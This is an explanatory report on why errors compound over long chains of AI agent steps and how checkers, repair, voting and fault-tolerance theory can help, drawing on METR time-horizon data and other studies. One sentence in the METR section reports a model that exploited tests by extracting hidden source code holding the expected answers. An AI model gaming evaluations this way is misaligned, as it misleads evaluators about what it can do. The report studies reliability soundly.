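# Can step-level checking make long chains of AI reasoning and action reliable?

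## What is step-level checking, and why would a long task need it?

Step-level checking means testing each intermediate result of a long automated task before any later step uses it. Interest in it has grown because language models now work as agents. An agent reads something, decides what to do, calls a tool such as a browser or a database, looks at the result and decides again, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of rounds. In each round, the model treats earlier results as correct, so one wrong figure near the start can spoil everything after it.

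Suppose a bank asks an agent to read a company's annual report, extract forty figures from its tables, convert them to one currency and fill in a spreadsheet. A *step* is any unit of reasoning or action whose output later steps use, such as finding the revenue table, copying a number or writing it into a cell. A *chain* is a sequence of dependent steps, which researchers call a trajectory when the steps are an agent's actions. The model that produces the steps is the *generator*. A *checker*, usually called a "verifier" in the literature, is anything that accepts or rejects a step. It might be a second language model that rereads the page, a program that tests whether a column adds up, or a person. In mathematics it might be a proof kernel, a small program that accepts a proof only if every line follows by fixed rules.

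Suppose the annual report gives revenue in thousands of dollars and the agent copies the number as plain dollars. The spreadsheet's formulas still run without an error, and the summary understates revenue by a factor of a thousand. A checker at the copying step would only need to compare one cell with one table, while someone who reads only the finished summary would have to work out which of hundreds of cells is wrong.

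### How small errors compound

Let ε, the per-step error rate, be the probability that a step is wrong given that everything before it was right. The first step is right with probability 1 − ε. If it is right, the second is right with probability 1 − ε too, so both are right with probability (1 − ε)². Carrying on through n steps gives

success = (1 − ε)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 10 steps has no errors about 90% of the time, and a chain of 100 steps about 37% of the time. For 1,000 steps, this falls to about 0.004%, or one attempt in about 23,000.

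The same equation gives the longest chain that still succeeds with some chosen probability s. Set (1 − ε)^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln s / ln(1 − ε)

For an error rate of 1% and a 50% chance of success, n is just under 69. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is approximately −ε, so n is approximately ln(1/s) divided by ε. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of the chain for the same chance of success.

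| Error rate per step | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | Longest chain with 50% success | Longest chain with 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 68 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 692 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 | 1,053 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived the same length formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and drew a hopeful lesson from it. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a test of short questions, but it doubles the length of task a model can finish. The last column is less encouraging, since raising reliability from 50% to 90% requires a chain between six and seven times shorter. Completing 1,000 steps with 90% reliability requires no more than about one error in 9,500 steps.

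### The argument that long answers must fail

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, used this arithmetic to argue against autoregressive language models. These models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, adding each to the input used to predict the next. The slides for his Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), show a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If any one token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that such models are doomed and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The argument dates back at least to a March 2023 slide deck that Sinha and colleagues cite.

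Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the disagreement to the algebra's assumptions, not the algebra itself, which nobody disputes. The two most important assumptions are that errors are independent of one another and that every error is fatal.

LeCun has acknowledged that he assumes errors are independent. He called this "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and a later version of his slide, in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), adds the words "assuming independence of errors". The formula actually requires only that ε stay the same from step to step, because ε is the chance of an error *given that everything before was right*. But ε can vary. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and the agent never errs on them, while on the other half it errs at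 2% of steps. The average error rate is 1%, but at 100 steps the agent completes about 57% of tasks without error, not the 37% the formula gives for a constant 1% rate, because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks. Whether real agents fail at a constant rate has to be measured.

*Beyond Exponential Decay (2025)* also challenges this assumption. It argues that the errors that matter are concentrated in a small fraction of key tokens, so an average over all tokens misdescribes the risk. Part of its evidence is that 96% of the cumulative attention weight in one model, Llama-3, falls on about 1% of the context. Attention shows which parts of a text the model draws on, so this is only indirect evidence of where the model goes wrong. Still, tokens do seem to be the wrong unit for measuring risk. In the spreadsheet task, most tokens barely affect the result, and its quality depends on a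 few decisions, such as which table, year and unit to use. Errors then compound over these decisions, which is a reason to count steps rather than tokens.

The assumption that errors are fatal matters more. A *fatal error* is one that no later step can repair, so the whole chain fails. The literature calls it "absorbing" because the process never leaves that state. LeCun's picture assumes fatality, since no continuation leads back once a sequence has left the tree of correct answers. But then e must be the rate of fatal errors, not of all mistakes. A model that writes a wrong sum, notices it two lines later and ends with the right answer has not left the tree, provided that an answer is judged by how it ends. A commenter in an online discussion, *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed*, replied that the probability of error can rise and then fall again when a model reasons in writing,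 though long outputs might still diverge for some other reason. Given this reply, LeCun's argument no longer proves that long outputs must fail, but how often models correct themselves remains an open question.

LeCun's recent statements narrow the gap further. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes systems in which one component generates candidate steps and another evaluates them and prunes the bad branches. He notes that programs can be run and proofs checked, and he does not count such systems as pure language models. On that view, a checker is at least part of the "major redesign". Miranda, from the opposite camp, draws much the same line, holding that the contrast worth studying is between generation with a checker and generation without one. In the slides for an April lecture, *World Models* (2026), LeCun omits the formula and bases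 his case against language models on their lack of planning and of a model of the physical world. Omitting the formula from one lecture is not a retraction, but his case evidently no longer depends on the compounding argument.

### Errors that a chain can survive

Suppose, then, that errors are repairable. At any moment the chain is either on track or in error. While it is on track, each step throws it into error with probability e. While it is in error, each step brings it back with probability r, the chance that someone or something notices the error and repairs it. If x is the probability that the chain is in error now, then one step later the probability is

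x′ = x(1 − r) + (1 − x)e

After many steps x stops changing. At that point the flow into error, (1 − x)e, equals the flow out of it, xr, and solving for x gives the long-run share of time that the chain spends in error:

x = e / (e + r)

If e is 1% and r is 9%, the chain is in error 10% of the time, whether it runs for 100 steps, 1,000 or 100,000. Without repair, the same error rate made an error almost certain in a chain of 1,000 steps. The compounding formula is the special case where r is zero, and x climbs towards certainty as 1 − (1 − e)^n.

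The value of x depends only on the ratio of r to e. Doubling the repair rate therefore helps exactly as much as halving the error rate, so a developer who cannot make the generator more accurate can still make progress by improving detection.

The model understates the problem in some respects. It uses a single r for every kind of error, whereas *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) splits the error state in two and gives each kind its own recovery rate. If an agent issues a malformed command, the program rejects it and the agent learns of the problem immediately, but a well-formed command that means the wrong thing runs silently. The figure in thousands of dollars is a silent error.

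Silent errors can go unnoticed for many steps. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examines 619 labelled failures of agents that operate a computer across several applications. The median delay between the root cause and the first explicit sign of trouble was 17 steps, and in 60% of the failures that ever showed such a sign, it came only at the final step. During that delay, r is close to zero for any system that relies on such signs. By the time one appears, undoing the original mistake is no longer enough, because later work depends on it.

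Other errors can't be undone. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in their own attempts at tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, which returns a success message. They demonstrated a repair for 57 errors, proved repair impossible for 15 and could not settle the other 57. They then restarted twelve models from just after each error. The best model completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with repair guidance. These rates include the unfixable errors, so they understate what the models could do with the fixable ones. Even so, the small gain from guidance suggests that fixing an error is often harder than finding it.

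If a fraction f of errors is never repaired, and each of these sinks the task, errors still compound, but more slowly. The chain succeeds with probability (1 − ef)^n, where e is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen3-8B, later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps in multi-turn tasks, as judged by a larger model, which suggests an f of roughly 81%. With that f and an e of 1%, the longest chain with an even chance of success grows from 68 steps to 85. This gain is small, but the estimate is pessimistic because some unrepaired errors do no harm. Making the chain ten times as long as the original 68 steps would require the system to repair nine errors in ten.

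Noticing an error also doesn't guarantee repairing it, and r requires both. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan and kept the false belief that had caused the old one to fail. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it would mostly leave out runs that a good repair had rescued, so these results can't be used to estimate r.

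### How a checker can be wrong

Step-level checking tries to raise r by looking for errors before they produce symptoms. It usually does this with a *gate*, an accept-or-reject check that a step must pass before the chain continues. If the gate rejects a step, the generator tries it again before any later step depends on the error.

A checker can accept a wrong step or reject a correct one. The *false-accept rate*, α, is the probability that it accepts a wrong step. The *true-accept rate*, β, is the probability that it accepts a correct step, so the probability that it rejects a correct step, the *false-alarm rate*, is 1 − β. In the spreadsheet task, a false accept lets the thousandfold error through. A false alarm wastes time by sending the agent back to extract a figure it already had right. If the checker keeps objecting, the agent may replace the right figure with a wrong one or never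 finish.

A checker has to be judged on both α, the chance that it accepts a wrong step, and β, the chance that it accepts a right one. A checker that accepts every step has a perfect β of 1, but its α is also 1. Rejecting every step gives a perfect α of 0 but stops the chain at the first step. If α and β are equal, the checker's verdict is uninformative, because wrong steps pass as often as right ones. A useful checker therefore needs a β higher than its α. Under good conditions, a checker that has an α of 10% and rejects few right steps cuts the error rate of accepted steps roughly tenfold.

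False accepts do outsized damage because an error that passes the check is then found only slowly, through its symptoms. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent that builds computational simulations and verifies each step before committing it. In 18 runs, it made 134 corrections. Only eight faults passed the check on their own step and entered the committed model, but repairing them took 17 corrections that reopened finished work. Two runs failed, and both involved such a fault. In one, the repair damaged the model. In the other, the repair worked but a second, undetected fault remained. The paper concludes that "Recovery can act only on what verification detects".

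Two of the eight faults lay in the plan. In both, the agent had carried out the step faithfully, and only at a later step did a missing detail become apparent. A checker that tests whether a step follows the plan will always pass such a step, which is correct by that standard. What α measures therefore depends on whether "wrong" means wrong by the instructions for that step or wrong for the task as a whole.

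### Checking the outcome, or taking a vote

The main alternative to checking every step is an *outcome check*, which examines only the finished result. It is often easier to specify, such as whether a program runs or a balance sheet balances. It also rightly ignores mistakes that the agent fixed along the way, and it can catch a faulty plan even when each step looks correct on its own.

In a long chain, an outcome check catches errors late and gives little information about where they occurred. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate per step, where every error is fatal, a perfect outcome check alone would require an average of about 23,000 complete attempts to get one clean chain. If failed steps were instead caught by a perfect check at each step and retried, a single attempt would need about ten retries, provided that a retry is as likely to succeed as any other try.

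An outcome check also covers only what its designer thought to test. Dokme and colleagues ran continuations in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal applications. The agent passed the task's own success test in 84 of them, but the original error remained in 40 of those 84, including some with a duplicate payment still in place.

*Voting* needs no checker. The system samples several answers to the same step and keeps the most common one. If three samples are each wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting works well for occasional slips in short answers that are easy to compare, such as a number in a cell. It is harder to use on free text, because two good paragraphs seldom match. Here too, the weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of keeping a running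 sum, and in preliminary tests majority voting only slightly lengthened the chains they could manage. An agent that overlooks the words "in thousands" on one reading may well overlook them on the next four, so that all five samples give the same wrong revenue. A separate checker has the same problem if it tends to overlook what the generator overlooks.

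## Do AI agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on?

The compounding formula assumes that an agent is as likely to go wrong at step 900 as at step 9. The largest set of relevant measurements comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, not by the number of steps, and records how often an agent succeeds at tasks of each length.

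### METR's time horizon

An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The agent's own working time is usually several times shorter.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out how METR arrives at the figure. Its suite contains 228 software tasks, each with a program that scores the result. Engineers attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it lacked enough valid timings and used an expert's value instead. METR then runs each agent on the tasks, normally six times per task, and fits a curve to the results:

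log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and a and b are numbers that METR fits to the data. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes by this measure. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Soon afterwards, METR began running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper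 limit to its abilities.

Cheating also complicates the measurement. METR's (2026) horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated runs where the model exploited the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task needs judgement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) extrapolates from a broader index of benchmarks and puts the best 80% horizon among the latest models at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026.

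All these numbers have wide margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

### A half-life for agents

An agent may manage an eight-hour task and fail at a sixteen-hour one, even if the longer task is just two of the shorter ones in a row. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He borrowed it from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant,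 then

success = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon. T is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. This is the compounding formula again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data that Ord used, had a T of 59 minutes, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute.

On this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. In METR's early data, horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length roughly four years after reaching 50%.

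Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He ran no formal test and called the result suggestive. He argued that if it held, long tasks probably consist of many subtasks that must all go right, and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. In the previous section's repair model, r would then be close to zero.

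The results for people did not fit a constant hazard rate. Those whom METR timed succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight such half-lives, so at a constant hazard rate their success rate would be 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but that is the value for six hours.) Their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also suggested that the result might come from pooling people of different ability, since the weaker ones would fail early and the success rate on long tasks would mostly reflect the stronger ones.

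### A hazard rate that falls

METR's 80% horizons allow a quick check of the half-life model. In the table, the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's Forethought essay, and those for two later models come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard rate were constant | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
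| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

Ord attributed the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to noise, which was reasonable for one model. But all three models fall short, and the two later models fall short by more.

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool of survival analysis. It adds one number, k, to the half-life formula:

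success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises over time, as it does for an ageing machine. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every agent, typically around 0.6, and a k of about 0.37 for people.

Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the simpler one. He also noted that k had hardly changed as models improved. Newer models fail less often at every task length, but the shape of the curve is much the same, and the gap between agents and people remains.

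The difference matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal far from it. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the formula gives these maximum task lengths:

| Success target | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human-like curve (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
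| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 10% | 33 hours | 74 hours | 257 hours |

A falling hazard rate makes success on very long tasks more likely than a constant rate would. On a 100-hour task, ten times its horizon, the typical agent would succeed about 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% in Ord's original model. This could be useful to someone who can easily check the finished result and make many attempts.

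This is bad news for high reliability. The 99% horizon drops from nine minutes to half a minute, and at a doubling time of seven months, the wait between 50% and 99% reliability grows from about four years to six. The top row can't be taken literally, though, because a person who succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks does not need a task of under half a second to be 99% reliable. The formula must break down somewhere before that.

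The data can't show where the 99% horizon lies. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, as Ord acknowledges, yet its 99% horizon is twenty times as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 will have to measure that directly on their own kind of work.

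### Errors within a single run

METR's scores record whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the hazard rates above come from comparing tasks of different lengths. Tracking errors within a single run requires a score for every step, and Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task to provide one.

They gave the model a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. Each turn specifies what to do and the dictionary stays in view, so the task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and any failure must be one of execution. They scored each turn by whether the model had updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake did not count again in later turns.

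The main experiment used four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run without errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Falling below 50% within 15 turns requires an average error rate of about 4.5% per turn, far higher than the model's first-turn accuracy would suggest.

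Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Two possible causes were the length of the text in front of the model and the growing number of its own mistakes in that text. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes were real. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while much larger models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. Adding errors to the history reduced accuracy even in the largest models, and more errors reduced it further. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its text, and another mistake is likely after a record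 full of mistakes.

Self-conditioning affects a chain only after the first error, so it makes no difference if every error is fatal. The base error rate and the growing length of the text limit how long a flawless run lasts. When errors can be repaired, as in the repair model, self-conditioning raises the chance of further errors while the system still needs to recover, so the chain spends more time in error than the simple formula predicts.

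Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did much better. The Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right rather than to continue the text. They also suggest that the model approaches each turn afresh because its earlier reasoning no longer appears in the history. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

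Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. One test measured how many words a model could look up at once, adding their values, with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 failed beyond six words. With thinking, the limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each addition is one step and any error makes the answer wrong, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps, and Gemini's to one in 540. These are rates of uncorrected errors, because a model can correct a slip while thinking. Adding a list of numbers is also easier than most long work, because the additions can happen in any order.

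Some obvious remedies worked less well. When the researchers told models to recheck the previous total at every turn, Gemma3's accuracy improved at first but then collapsed sooner, because the checks filled its context window. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Deleting older turns from the context helped considerably, but that works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs. An agent filling in a spreadsheet, for example, may need to remember a choice of currency made 200 steps earlier.

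An artificial sum doesn't show how common self-conditioning is in real work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged by hand that a similar pattern appeared in about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions that require research), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). They warn that deciding which steps in such tasks are correct is subjective. The experiments also cover only models from 2025. Since thinking removed the effect in Qwen3, newer agents that think before each action should show less of it. But their histories still contain the results of earlier actions, and a wrong file or a false note can mislead a model even if it isn't imitating its own mistakes.

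### How the hazard rate can fall while errors rise

Hamilton finds that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, while Sinha and colleagues find that they become more error-prone. Both can be true because the hazard rate for a whole set of tasks is an average over the runs still going. Runs on hard tasks fail early, which leaves a growing share of runs on easy tasks, so the average can fall even if agents become more error-prone within each run.

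Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 hard tasks and 1,000 easy ones, and on both kinds it is more likely to fail in each successive hour.

| Hour | Failure rate on hard tasks | Failure rate on easy tasks | Hard tasks still going | Easy tasks still going | Failure rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 600 | 990 | 20.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 3% | 300 | 970 | 16.5% |
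| 4 | 70% | 4% | 120 | 941 | 11.5% |

The agent gets worse at every single task, yet the overall failure rate falls by almost half. The general rule is exact when time runs continuously:

change in the overall hazard rate = average change within tasks − variance of the hazard rates among surviving tasks

If the hazard rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks, the first term is zero and the overall rate must fall over time. We should therefore expect a k below 1 when tasks vary in risk, even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

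METR's results are good evidence that its tasks vary in this way. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would succeed in all six runs on only 1.6% of these tasks. Most of the uncertainty about whether it will complete a two-hour task therefore comes from which task it is, rather than from chance during the run.

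The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Success rates hardly fall over that range, so the hazard rate there looks close to zero, regardless of how failures occur within the runs. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

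Agents may still become less likely to fail as they work. An agent might face most of its risk at the start, when it has to understand the request and choose an approach, or at the few actions that change something outside its own notes. METR's success rates can't distinguish either pattern from the effect of mixing easy and hard tasks. To do that, researchers would have to record when the decisive error occurred in each failed run and compare runs of the same task.

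The distinction matters for anyone relying on repeated attempts. A 6% success rate on 100-hour tasks might mean that each attempt at any task has a 6% chance of success, so about 16 attempts would be enough on average. Or it might mean that the agent always succeeds at 6% of the tasks and never at the rest, so retrying would not help. GPT-5's results lie between these extremes.

### Repeated runs and real work

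An average success rate hides this difference, so some researchers measure consistency directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 14 models on two benchmarks and asked, among other things, whether an agent that solves a task once will solve it again. They found that reliability had improved only slightly across the models, while accuracy had risen much more. Part of the reason may be that a model becomes more accurate but less consistent when it goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time. Both measures improve as it goes from there to solving the task nearly every time.

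Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten models repeatedly on tasks of increasing length. In software engineering, performance on the longest tasks was about half that on the shortest, while in document processing it hardly changed. A plausible explanation is that errors in documents are less likely to spread. If an agent miscopies one of forty figures, the other 39 can still be right, whereas a faulty function may break every part of a program that calls it. The strongest models were the most prone to collapse into confused or repetitive behaviour, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to their more ambitious plans.

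The kind of work matters as much for the newest models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily scored tasks in METR's original suite. Naam compares figures from OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolated horizon at 80% success is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison is rough because the 26.7 hours is not a direct measurement and, as Naam discusses, some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. But even if OpenAI's figure were ten times too low, the 80% horizon on its own work would be about two hours.

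## What does the theory of fault tolerance promise?

Engineers faced compounding errors long before language models, because early computers ran on relays and vacuum tubes that sometimes failed. The classic treatment is John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures from 1952 that was published in 1956. Von Neumann modelled a machine as a network of simple components, each of which independently gives the wrong output with probability ε.

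One of his examples is a memory cell that passes its stored bit back to itself at every tick and flips it by mistake with probability ε. After s ticks, the bit is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s

With an error rate of 1% per tick, the cell has a 57% chance of holding the original bit after 100 ticks and about a 50% chance after 1,000. These chances are higher than the compounding formula gives, because a second flip can undo the first. But at 50%, reading the cell is no better than guessing what it once stored.

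### A majority gate that can fail

To correct errors, von Neumann proposed running three copies of a computation and passing their outputs through a majority gate, which outputs whatever value at least two of its three inputs share. But the gate is made of the same unreliable parts as everything else.

Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the other two. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η), and all three with probability η³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The gate's output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives

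η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each input is wrong 10% of the time and the gate fails 1% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Three such outputs can feed another gate, and so on. The table starts from inputs that are wrong 20% of the time.

| Gate failure rate ε | After 1 vote | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.03% |
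| 8% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 35.4% | 50% |

To find where the error rate settles, set η′ equal to η. One solution is always ½, the state of total ignorance. Dividing it out leaves a quadratic equation with the solutions

η = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

When ε is above 1/6, the number under the root is negative, so the error rate can settle only at ½. When ε is below 1/6, the smaller solution is a stable error rate, roughly ε + 3ε² when ε is small, and any starting error rate below ½ moves towards it. Repeated voting then removes almost all inherited errors, leaving an error rate little higher than the gate's own.

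A gate failure rate below 1/6 is necessary but not sufficient for von Neumann's full construction, because the machine has to compute as well as vote. The inputs to a computing component are different pieces of data, so their errors add up, whereas errors among copies of the same data can be outvoted. His proof alternates computing with voting and requires a failure rate below 0.73%. The construction also roughly triples the number of components for each level of depth, so a computation 20 levels deep would need billions, and he called the procedure impractical.

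Von Neumann's better design carries each bit on a bundle of many lines and puts a "restoring organ", a bank of majority gates, after the components that compute. With large enough bundles, the final error can be as small as the designer likes. According to *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026), the redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes alternating between computing and correcting as the hallmark of his method, and later constructions kept it. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) credits Hajek and Weller, and Evans and Schulman, with later finding the exact noise level at which reliable computation becomes impossible for gates with an odd number of inputs.

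### Voting on every step of a chain

Chains of model calls have an advantage over von Neumann's circuits when the answers are easy to compare, because an ordinary program can count the votes with a failure rate of practically zero. The limit of 1/6 on the gate's failure rate then no longer matters. The reliability of the vote depends on whether the generator produces the right answer more often than each wrong one, and by how much.

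Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out how many votes a chain needs. At each step the system votes among m independent samples. Let γ be the margin, meaning the probability of the right answer minus that of the likeliest wrong one. Let A be the number of possible wrong answers, n the number of steps and δ the acceptable chance that the whole chain fails. Then it is enough to take

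m = (2/γ²) ln(An/δ)

samples per step.

The proof compares the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each sample scores +1 if it is right, −1 if it is that wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least γ, and the wrong answer can tie or win only if the average over the m samples is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−mγ²/2). Summed over the A wrong answers, the probability that the vote fails is at most A·e^(−mγ²/2), which is δ/n for the m above. If the chain fails, some step must have been the first to go wrong. Each of the n steps has at most a δ/n chance of being that step, so the chain fails with probability at most δ. This last sum, called a *union bound*, holds whether or not failures at different steps are related.

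For a chain with two possible answers at each step and a 1% limit on total failure, the formula gives these numbers of samples per step:

| How often a sample is right | Margin γ | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 24 | 39 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 36 | 58 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 576 | 922 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 57,565 | 92,104 |

A chain a thousand times longer needs only 1.6 times as many samples at each step, but halving the margin γ quadruples the number. The formula also overstates how many samples a good generator needs. If samples are right 99% of the time, an exact calculation shows that five per step are enough for 1,000 steps and 11 for a million. Three would leave a 26% chance of failure over 1,000 steps. Numbers this small make it practical to vote at every step of a million-step task, which a system named MAKER has tried.

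### What feedback is worth

Because of the logarithm in the formula, voting needs slightly more samples per step as the chain grows. Zhao and colleagues prove that on some tasks no better way of using samples can avoid this increase.

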